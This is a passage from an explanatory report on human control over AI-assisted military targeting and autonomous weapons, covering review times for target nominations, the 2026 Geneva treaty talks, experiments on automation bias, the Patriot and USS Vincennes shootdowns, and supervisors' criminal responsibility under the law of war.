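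The Lieber Institute analysis gives the 20-second review time as fact and the 10 percent as a reported figure, and does not mention the denial. Both figures rest on anonymous testimony and may not describe every unit or every stage of the war. But the denial mostly concerns what the rules required, and officers could have broken those rules, or followed them and still taken only 20 seconds. Records of how long reviews took would help settle the matter, but the military has not published any.

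A New York Times investigation in December 2024 put more weight on commanders' orders. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed military records. They found that on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack, Israel's military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to strike a much wider range of targets, including low-ranking fighters, and to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers were only rarely allowed to risk ten or more civilian lives.

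If the limit was 20 civilian deaths, an officer who spent an hour reviewing a target and correctly expected 15 could still have approved the strike. The software would have been doing what the commanders wanted, and the moral question would be whether their limit was defensible. Abraham's sources had described similar limits, so the accounts largely agree on this point.

The evidence for the limits is stronger than the evidence for the 20-second reviews, because it comes from more people and from documents. But it does not rule out the software as a cause, since attacking thousands of low-ranking fighters would have been hard without a quick way to list them. If the army really did stop asking officers to examine the underlying data, commanders also seem to have chosen the short reviews, and they share responsibility for the weak control with the officers who exercised it.

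The Lieber Institute analysis acknowledges that Israeli rules differ markedly from American doctrine. It still concludes that a flexible standard can lead to oversight in name only when there are enough targets, and it recommends minimum review protocols and stricter control for riskier functions.

### Control before launch

A person with seconds to approve a target might exercise more control by making the important decisions earlier. For an autonomous weapon, this means limiting where and how long it may search and what type of target it may attack. A 2020 report by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues, for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, lists such limits as one form of human control, alongside measures to keep civilians out of the area and arrangements for a person to supervise the weapon and intervene.

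For example, a commander might send a Harpy to search an uninhabited stretch of coast for 20 minutes and attack only the radar of a particular air-defence system. A News points out that someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. That would matter less here because no civilian owns such a radar and nobody lives nearby. The commander can confirm this before launch with maps, recent images and a lawyer's advice, which may be better than having three seconds to react to a video feed.

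Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting, made a related argument in 2019 about ordinary air strikes. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on a planned target may see only coordinates and have to trust that other people have verified them. Control is spread across the planning staff, so a rule that covered only the person who releases the weapon would miss most of it.

The main objection is that conditions change after launch. The enemy may move the radar next to a hospital, or families may return to the coast. Harpy detects radar signals and would not detect either change. The duty to cancel the attack might then apply, but without a video link there might be no way to find out in time.

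A simple model shows how quickly an early judgment can go out of date. Suppose an event that would change the commander's mind occurs at random in the search area, on average once every four hours. The chance that none has occurred after t hours is e^(−t/4), which is about 94 percent after 15 minutes and 37 percent after four hours. If civilians are spread evenly, doubling the area doubles the rate of such events, so a looser limit on either area or time calls for a tighter limit on the other.

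Defenders of early control can reply that older weapons have the same problem. If the Tomahawks that hit the Minab school were flying to coordinates supplied in advance, as Matviyuk believes, their operators may not have seen the children either. But somebody could have examined each missile's aim point before launch, whereas a commander using a loitering munition has to be right about everything the weapon might find.

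A radio link that lets a supervisor call off the attack would help, but enemies can jam it, which is one reason armies want autonomy. Limits on target type suit radars and warships, which have recognisable signatures, but work less well for people, because a sensor cannot easily tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle or a soldier who is trying to surrender. According to A News, the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

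### The UN talks of 2026

The main international talks on these questions take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

A group of government experts has been discussing autonomous weapons since 2017, and its latest mandate ran from 2024 to 2026. At its March 2026 session, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute analysis. The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

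In early September, the experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be binding. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the text behind closed doors. Its account, which IANS summarises, relies on documents and three people familiar with the talks. They said the two delegations had removed a requirement for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack, a requirement that autonomous weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and a provision on ethical considerations. The US State Department and the Russian Foreign Ministry did not respond to the newspaper.

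Human Rights Watch added that the final text no longer mentions explainability, traceability, or the design and development of weapons. Roff and Moyes's 2016 list included several of these ideas, and the United States had itself endorsed explainability, traceability and reliability as a member of NATO. Without them, it is harder to ensure that anyone understands a system well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

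The American and Russian delegations did not get everything removed. The elements still say that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, although the United States had rejected the word "control" in March. They also restrict systems that cannot operate within the law of war.

The dropped provision on reviewing targets may matter most to people who supervise decision-support systems. The talks concern autonomous weapons, and a treaty on those weapons might not apply to a system in which a person approves each strike.

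The convention's Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. They wanted a treaty within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays The Guardian's reporting. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition had also asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

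The Guardian reported that more than 100 states wanted new law, while Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 that supported a treaty. China, Iran and Ukraine were among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports from the same source that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, all of which are developing AI weapons, preferred a non-binding agreement. The United States would not commit to a binding treaty and proposed a five-year timetable. But it said that Presidents Trump and Xi had talked that week about the need for human control over autonomous weapons.

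Activists blamed both Russia and the United States for the weak result. Diplomats who took part told The Guardian that Russia had stalled in bad faith, while the American delegation had looked for wording that everyone could accept.

Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters, so the parties compromised on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the word as "elaborate". The experts will work on an instrument through 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

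Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. She said one was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate. It pointed to a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, which 163 states had backed in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

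Stop Killer Robots has named the UN General Assembly as another place to negotiate a treaty, where no single country could block one. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions left the consensus process of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for a similar reason and completed their own treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have never joined that treaty.

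## How well do supervisors catch the machine's errors?

American and Russian diplomats reportedly removed human review of targets from the Geneva text. Such review would protect civilians only if the reviewers noticed when the software was wrong. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1990s, often with pilots, doctors and student volunteers, and have found that people both accept wrong advice from machines and reject good advice. The military evidence is thinner, and much of it comes from surveys, simulations and reconstructions of a few accidents.

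### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine did not flag

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss what the machine did not flag. Suppose the software labels the warehouse at the edge of town "missile storage" when it is really a grain store. An analyst who confirms the label despite the grain trucks in the picture has followed wrong advice. Now suppose the label is right, but a clinic has opened at the back of the building and the software shows no warning. An analyst who takes the missing warning to mean that no civilians are there may never look for them. Researchers find the first error easier to measure because they can compare the machine's advice with what the person did. To measure the second, they have to establish what the person would have noticed unaided.

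Supervisors miss errors partly because relying on automation saves effort. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who did much of the early research, wrote in 1996 that people use automated output as a shortcut instead of carefully seeking and processing information themselves. Saving effort is much of the reason for using AI in targeting. Twenty people could not do the work of 2,000 if they rechecked everything the software had done.

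People also learn to trust a machine that has usually been right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more of these errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has checked 300 labels and found 297 correct has learned that checking rarely finds an error, and has had little practice at recognising one.

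Better software can still reduce the total number of mistakes, but by less than its accuracy suggests. If the software is wrong 10 percent of the time and the supervisor misses 10 percent of its errors, 1 nomination in 100 is a mistake that gets through. If an improved version is wrong 2 percent of the time but the supervisor misses 40 percent of its errors, 0.8 in 100 is a mistake that gets through. The software's error rate has fallen by 80 percent, but the rate of uncaught mistakes has fallen by only 20 percent.

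Time pressure makes a machine's errors harder to catch. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier experiments with civilian tasks. Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. Time pressure affected their performance with or without software to help them, and they agreed with many of the software's wrong recommendations. In Tatasciore and Loft (2024), people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions spotted fewer of the software's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. The luggage experiment shows that rushed people also make mistakes without a machine, so automation bias does not explain every bad decision made in a hurry.

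Following the machine is not always a sign of bias. Suppose the software labels objects correctly with probability m, an analyst working alone does so with probability h, and their mistakes are independent. If there are only two possible labels and the two disagree, the chance that the software is right is m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]. If the software is right 95 percent of the time and the analyst 80 percent, the software will be right in 83 percent of disagreements. An analyst who sides with it will sometimes follow wrong advice, but would make more mistakes by ignoring it. The Pentagon's 2024 figures for recognising objects were about 60 percent for Maven and 84 percent for human analysts. At those rates, the software would be right in only 22 percent of disagreements.

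Even 83 percent may not be enough to justify a strike, because a mistaken approval can kill people, while a mistaken refusal often leaves time to look again. A supervisor who disagrees with the software therefore has good reason to seek more evidence before trusting either judgment.

### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's correct advice. The harm depends on the advice. If a commander wrongly dismisses the software's label on a real missile store, the strike does not happen, and the enemy may later fire the missiles. If the software raises its estimate of civilian deaths from two to 30 because a drone has filmed patients arriving, a commander who dismisses the new figure as a glitch and approves the strike may kill those patients.

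*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research suggesting that people distrust a system more after it has failed, even if it is normally reliable. People who know nothing about a technology may also fear and reject it, and those who are very confident in their own ability may dismiss its advice unfairly. Other research suggests that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise.

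The same supervisor can make both errors, for example by trusting the software's vehicle labels too much and its estimates of civilian harm too little. Aversion can also be hard to distinguish from other motives. The commanders who reportedly set aside warnings about old data before the Minab strike may have believed the warnings but been too rushed to act on them.

Official texts focus more on automation bias. A 2023 political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel in ways that reduce it. One reason for this emphasis, according to Kahn and colleagues, is that AI errors tend to be plausible, so people are likely to believe them.

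### Friend or foe, in nine countries

In a journal article published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn studied how people's background in AI affects their willingness to follow its advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

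Participants decided whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's by comparing features such as the shape of its wings and tail with a guide. They started with five untimed practice rounds, learning immediately after each whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from a supposed team member, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The description also said that the team member either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested and trained. The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so about half were wrong. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. Those in a control condition received no recommendation,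 and their first answer stood.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers in about 20 percent of the rounds with AI advice. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If the same pattern holds in armed forces, a short introduction to AI could make staff trust it more before longer experience makes them more careful.

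The study is weaker evidence about automation bias than its title suggests, because changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who know they are guessing have good reason to listen to an extensively tested source. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time when the advice came from an AI, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

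Some evidence suggests that people with more background in AI were also better at choosing when to switch. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. But few people were at the top of the scale, since only 25 in the whole survey correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

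Participants switched their answers most often for a human analyst when the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in training.

### West Point cadets against civilians

Members of the public do not approve targets, so Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey in return for a small amount of credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

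The cadets knew more about AI and were more sceptical of its accuracy. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points. Among the cadets, those who disagreed were in the majority by 7 points. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of their practice answers right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians.

To measure automation bias, the researchers looked only at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 20 of 516 such rounds (3.9 percent), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). These totals include rounds in which the AI was right and participants therefore had no wrong advice to follow.

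The researchers also ran a statistical model on 870 easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes towards it. The modelled chance of following the wrong advice was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. These rates are about twice the earlier figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, mainly because they leave out the half of the rounds in which the advice was right. The modelled rates are more useful for judging a supervisor because they measure how often people follow the machine's advice when it is wrong.

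These figures may still overstate people's reliability. The 870 rounds appear to include some in which participants had already made the same mistake as the AI, so they had no correct answer to give up. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice, they would have given up about 11 percent of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are almost identical, at 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians, but they are much harder to interpret. The researchers seem to have counted every round in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch. Since the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, participants would by that count have "rejected" roughly nine in ten of its correct recommendations. In many of those rounds, the participant had probably already given the same answer as the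 AI, such as calling an aircraft friendly, and so had no reason to switch.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their first answers, but they still conclude that participants were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The figures support this conclusion only if people who already agreed with the AI are excluded. The finding that cadets are less prone to automation bias is sounder, because it depends only on people who changed their answers.

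The cadets also seem to have used advice more carefully than the civilians. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in training, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group, so some of what looks like automation bias may be a more general readiness to defer to advisers.

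The researchers suggest that West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better, but they cannot show it. The academy selects its students, and all the cadets attended an American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians were also surveyed in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI chatbots became widely popular in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap matters little, since the task requires no knowledge of AI.

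The survey also differed greatly from work in a targeting cell, because the cadets had not yet served as officers and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The experiment could not test whether people miss what a machine fails to flag, as some Central Command staff reportedly did before Minab, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answers.

### Four seconds to decide

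Salatino and colleagues studied the decision to attack more directly. They asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone pilots and decide whether to attack. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others, either because there were no enemies or because the risk to civilians and infrastructure outweighed the military benefit. The remaining scenarios were moral dilemmas, in which attacking could harm civilians and holding back could put allied troops at risk. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without a recommendation from an AI. After each decision, they saw its outcome and rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

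The researchers report no effect of time pressure on participants' decisions, although they had expected people in a hurry to rely more on the AI and therefore decide differently. Participants attacked in 96 percent of the clearly justified cases, 2 percent of the clearly wrong ones and 60 percent of the dilemmas. The type of scenario is the only factor the researchers report as having a significant effect on these rates. They do not report how often participants followed wrong advice, so the experiment cannot be compared directly with the one at West Point.

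Participants did feel less responsible when they had the AI and when they had less time. The average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with 4. The effect of time pressure was clearest in the dilemmas, where the rating fell from 74 to 70. These are small changes on a 200-point scale, and most participants still felt largely responsible. Salatino and colleagues take the effect of time pressure as support for the idea that such pressure may lead people to rely too much on machines, but someone can feel less responsible for a decision and still make it with the same care.

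Even 15 seconds is less than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer said he spent on each target Lavender had marked. The Brussels participants almost never attacked when the scenario clearly ruled it out, so quick decisions can be sound if the screen shows the facts that matter. If the screen leaves out a clinic, more time will help only if the supervisor has another source to check.

### Fifty wrong targets in 1,000

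Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets in a day and 50 of them are wrong. If supervisors follow wrong advice at the cadets' modelled rate of 8.3 percent, they will approve about four of the 50. At the civilians' rate of 18.2 percent, they will approve about nine. With the model's uncertainty, the ranges are roughly two to six for the cadets and eight to 11 for the civilians.

These are only the mistakes people make by changing their minds to agree with the machine. A supervisor who would have misread the picture anyway will also approve a wrong nomination. The cadets got 23 percent of their practice rounds wrong, and at that rate supervisors would approve another 11 or 12 of the 50 wrong nominations, for a total of about 16. The experiment can't be used to estimate how many of the 950 correct nominations supervisors would reject.

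The rates could be higher in real targeting for several reasons. Half of the advice in the experiment was wrong, while only one nomination in 20 is wrong in this example. People who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, as Lyell and Coiera's review suggests. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation. A supervisor usually sees the label before looking at the building, which makes it easier to see what the label suggests. In the easier rounds, the picture had enough evidence to expose a mistake. But if the image, the label and the estimate of civilian harm all depend on the same outdated record, even a careful supervisor may approve almost every nomination based on it.

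Other features could make the rates lower. Analysts have more training than students who have just completed five practice rounds, and they may have an hour instead of 10 seconds. They can ask for a new image or consult another source, and they know that people may die if they are wrong. Several people also normally review each target. If three reviewers each missed 8.3 percent of the errors independently, all three would miss about one error in 1,750. But reviewers who read the same folder are not independent. If the second and third approve a target because the first did, the three together are hardly more likely to catch an error than one person.

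### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. On 23 March, its software classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer with a code, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

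Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. The cascade began with an error in an automated decision aid, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it worse.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed wrong advice, but it is less clear that they relied on the machine too much. They believed a missile was coming at them, and the one check they had seemed to confirm it. If the system's record gave reason to doubt its classifications, the people who chose the settings and trained the crews were better placed to know it. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about AI: if an organisation's standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and is not an individual's automation bias.

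### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracks with other information on the crew's screens. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) attributes the shootdown largely to automation bias, writing that Aegis mislabelled the airliner with the icon of an Iranian fighter and that the crew fired despite contradictory data. Kahn and colleagues count the same event as algorithm aversion, because they believe the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis.

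The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) supports neither version as worded. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigating team compared the crew's testimony with the data Aegis had recorded. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the findings and noted that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Crew members had to make that judgement, and they entered the label "F-14", the fighter Iran was flying from the same airfield.

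The mistake probably began with a reading from the wrong aircraft. Flight 655 was transmitting a normal civilian code, but early in its flight the ship's identification supervisor picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The equipment read codes from aircraft at a chosen distance, and this setting did not follow a moving target automatically. The supervisor had set it to the distance of the airfield, which served both civilian and military flights. Unusual atmospheric conditions may have carried a signal from a military aircraft on the ground there. The supervisor announced an F-14, and the crew entered the airliner into the system under that name. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre challenged the label.

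In the last minute or so, a sailor responsible for tracking aircraft reported several times that the plane was descending towards the ship, although his console would have shown it climbing steadily. Medical specialists who advised the inquiry suggested that he had seen what he expected to see under stress, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Three others on watch supported his belief, but it is not clear that they reached it independently.

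Captain Will Rogers's main adviser on air defence passed on the reports without checking the screen in front of him, which would have shown the climb. The adviser testified that he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had less than a minute to make the final decision, according to General George Crist, who headed Central Command. The airliner was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit it.

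On this evidence, Crootof is right that the system carried a fighter label and that the crew acted on it, but the label was the crew's own mistake. Kahn and colleagues are right that the ship's data contradicted what the crew believed, at least about the plane's altitude. But Aegis had not identified an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to reject. The adviser came closest to algorithm aversion, since he relied on his colleagues' reports when accurate data was available, but he does not appear to have looked at the data and decided that it was wrong. The better explanation is that the crew expected an attack and trusted one another's reports. The identification supervisor did misread a machine's signal, but the machine had not shown which aircraft the signal came from.

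The recordings are stronger evidence than the crew's memories, and they also showed that the Pentagon's first public account was wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told reporters that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

It is less certain whether correct information would have saved the plane. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought this unlikely. He also argued that without the F-14 label, the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" and would probably have acted the same way, because it was flying towards the ship, it had not answered repeated warnings, and there was almost no time left.

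Crowe recommended that the large screens the captain used, which could not show altitude in real time, indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crist gave the air-defence adviser a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to ensure that his information was accurate. Crowe considered the adviser's performance not culpable and recommended against the letter, and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

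## When is a supervisor criminally responsible for a wrong strike?

Nobody stood trial for shooting down Flight 655, and supervisors who approve or fail to stop a wrong strike rarely face charges. They may have broken the law of war, but a breach is a war crime only if the person had a guilty state of mind, and carelessness is not enough. Lawyers disagree most about supervisors who suspected the target was wrong but let the strike go ahead.

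### Who must verify and who must cancel

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions required in an attack. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify the target. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, so a staff with time and a spare drone must do more than a crew under fire. The type of target also matters. A SIPRI report (2022), co-written by the criminal lawyer Marta Bo, suggests that attackers may be able to rely more on automated information for a military base than for a building that is military only because of its use. The warehouse at the edge of town is the second kind, so its label needs closer checking.

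The commander who approves the strike clearly bears this duty. So do the officers who develop the target and choose the weapon, because they plan the attack. It is unclear whether an analyst who confirmed a label weeks earlier bears it. A staff judge advocate gives advice and normally does not plan the attack or decide on it.

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar argues that people who merely authorise a target profile produced by AI cannot properly assess whether the target is lawful, because they see the software's conclusion without the circumstances needed to interpret the data. This argument is persuasive for an officer who sees only a name and a score. It is less persuasive for users of a system like Maven, who can look at the image behind a label if they have time.

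Under Article 57, the duty to cancel or suspend an attack extends beyond those who plan or decide on it. Bo (2022) writes in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it also covers the people who carry out the attack. An operator who sees a school bus stop outside the warehouse would therefore have to cancel or suspend the strike.

A speaker at a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, IIHL (2021), said that the duty to take precautions falls on people with the authority and practical capability to take them. Britain has declared the same about the duty to cancel an attack. Switzerland once had a reservation that most of the precautions bound only officers commanding a battalion or more, but it withdrew the reservation in 2005. On the British view, a junior analyst who sees the bus but has no power to stop the missile does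 not breach the duty to cancel, though the analyst can still warn someone who does have that power.

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, but they are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them obligatory. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has identified customary rules that match the protocol's duties to verify and to cancel. The United States accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions, although it has disputed how the ICRC derived some of its rules.

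### When a breach becomes a war crime

Failing to verify a target is not in itself a war crime under the protocol or under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Unlawful attacks are crimes under both treaties, but the two define them differently.

Under the protocol, making civilians the object of an attack is a war crime if the attacker does so wilfully and the attack causes death or serious injury. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects, even if nobody is hurt.

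A disproportionate attack can be a war crime even when the target is lawful. The protocol covers an attacker who knows that the civilian harm will be excessive. The Rome Statute requires the harm to be "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" military advantage, and the words "clearly" and "overall" both make conviction harder. Suppose the warehouse does hold missiles and the estimate in the folder is two civilian deaths. A commander who approves the strike knows that two people will probably die, but this is a crime only if the commander also knows that their deaths would be clearly excessive. Under the court's Elements of Crimes, a text that guides its judges, the accused must also have personally made this value judgement. A commander who never weighed the deaths against the missiles may therefore be harder to convict than one who weighed them and went ahead.

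Many wrong strikes based on AI output would fit neither crime well, because the attackers did not aim at civilians but also did not make sure they would hit a military target. The law of war forbids such indiscriminate attacks. According to Bo, errors by autonomous weapons are more likely to breach this rule than the ban on attacking civilians directly, yet neither treaty makes breaching it a separate war crime. Courts have instead treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, as the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did in Blaškić and Galić and the ICC did in Ntaganda. Bo considers this an awkward solution, because a person who attacks indiscriminately is usually taking a risk with civilians' lives rather than trying to kill them.

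Failure to verify a target can still matter in court. SIPRI notes that judges and scholars have called attacks indiscriminate when the attackers took no precautions, especially if they did not seek precise information about the target. Such a failure may also help prove that a commander meant to hit civilians.

### Intention, risk and carelessness

Criminal lawyers distinguish several states of mind. A commander who wants the patients in a clinic to die has direct intent. One who wants only to destroy the building, but is practically certain that the patients will die, has indirect intent. A reckless commander knows there is a serious and unjustified risk of killing them and goes ahead. Civil-law countries such as Germany use a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees the harm and accepts it. A negligent commander does not notice a risk that a careful officer would have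 noticed.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule provides otherwise. The accused must mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". If the crime depends on a fact, such as a building being a clinic, the accused must know that fact.

The ICC's judges first read this broadly. According to Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, the pre-trial judges in the Lubanga case held in 2007 that foreseeing and accepting a risk was enough. In 2009, the judges in Bemba required "virtual certainty" instead, and the trial judges in Lubanga and Katanga later took the same line. Under the Katanga standard, the accused must find it nearly impossible to foresee the harm not happening. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) likewise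 treats Katanga as ruling out recklessness. Most scholars accept the strict reading, but some still defend the earlier one.

None of these cases involved a targeting staff. Thomas Lubanga, for instance, was convicted of using child soldiers. It is also unsettled whether the word "intentionally" in the definition of attacking civilians sets a standard separate from Article 30.

The protocol's word "wilfully" is broader. The Red Cross interprets it in its commentary to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and the Yugoslav tribunal agreed. The UN mission relied on the same reading when it called the Minab strike reckless. The same evidence could therefore lead to a conviction in a national court that applies the protocol and an acquittal at the ICC. The ICC might never hear the case, because neither Iran nor the United States has joined it. It could normally judge a strike by one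 on the other only if the country attacked accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the matter.

A good argument against letting recklessness count is that it could blur the line between attacking civilians and causing lawful collateral damage, as Jens David Ohlin, an American law professor, warned in 2013. Any commander who strikes a missile store in a town knows that bystanders may die, even if the strike is proportionate. If accepting that risk amounted to attacking civilians intentionally, the commander would be a war criminal. Courts could avoid this by applying recklessness only to doubts about the target. A commander who strikes a building that may well be a clinic would then be reckless, while one who strikes a confirmed missile store near a clinic would be judged only under the proportionality rule.

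### Failing to press abort

A supervisor in the loop acts by approving a strike, but a supervisor on the loop may only watch, and it is less certain that doing nothing can be a war crime.

Most national legal systems accept that people can commit a crime by omission if they had a duty to prevent the harm. A parent who lets a child starve is the usual example. Article 86 of the protocol requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. The Rome Statute has no such general rule because its negotiators could not agree on the requirements. Scholars disagree on whether the court can still prosecute ordinary omissions. Command responsibility is a separate rule that covers superiors who fail to control their subordinates.

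The wording of the crimes can also make it harder to hold a supervisor responsible for failing to act. Liability for an omission fits best with crimes defined by a result, because a court can ask whether the missing action would have prevented that result. The protocol's crimes fit because they require death or serious injury. The Rome Statute instead punishes "directing" or "launching" an attack, and it is hard to argue that someone who watched a weapon select its target directed the attack.

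Suppose a supervisor watches a loitering munition turn towards a bus and does not press abort. A prosecutor would first have to show that the supervisor had a duty to stop it. Bo thinks the duty to suspend an attack is an important basis for holding such people responsible, even though one could object that monitoring an autonomous weapon is different from carrying out an attack.

The supervisor must also have been able to stop the weapon. Suppose it hits 12 seconds after selecting its target, the abort signal takes two seconds to arrive, and the supervisor needs eight seconds to recognise a bus. That leaves two seconds to spare. If two munitions select buses at once and the supervisor can examine only one at a time, they cannot stop both in time. The supervisor could not be guilty of failing to stop the second attack, however alert they were.

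Finally, the supervisor must have had the required state of mind. Under the ICC's strict standard, they must have wanted the weapon to hit the bus or been virtually certain that it would. Where recklessness is enough, a supervisor who thought "that may be a bus" and let the weapon continue could be guilty. A supervisor who looked away and never saw the bus would be at most negligent. But many national courts treat people who deliberately avoid finding out as if they knew.

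In *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), Bo argues that, at least in some uses of autonomous weapons, the ability to supervise, intervene and stop an attack should be a precondition for criminal responsibility for failing to stop it. She warns that without such control there would be no accountability for unlawful attacks by these weapons, so she proposes a treaty obligation to preserve it. Her precondition would give armies an incentive to remove the abort button, since doing so could protect supervisors from prosecution. Some accountability would remain, however, because a prosecutor could still charge a commander for launching an attack on a crowded town with a weapon that nobody can recall.

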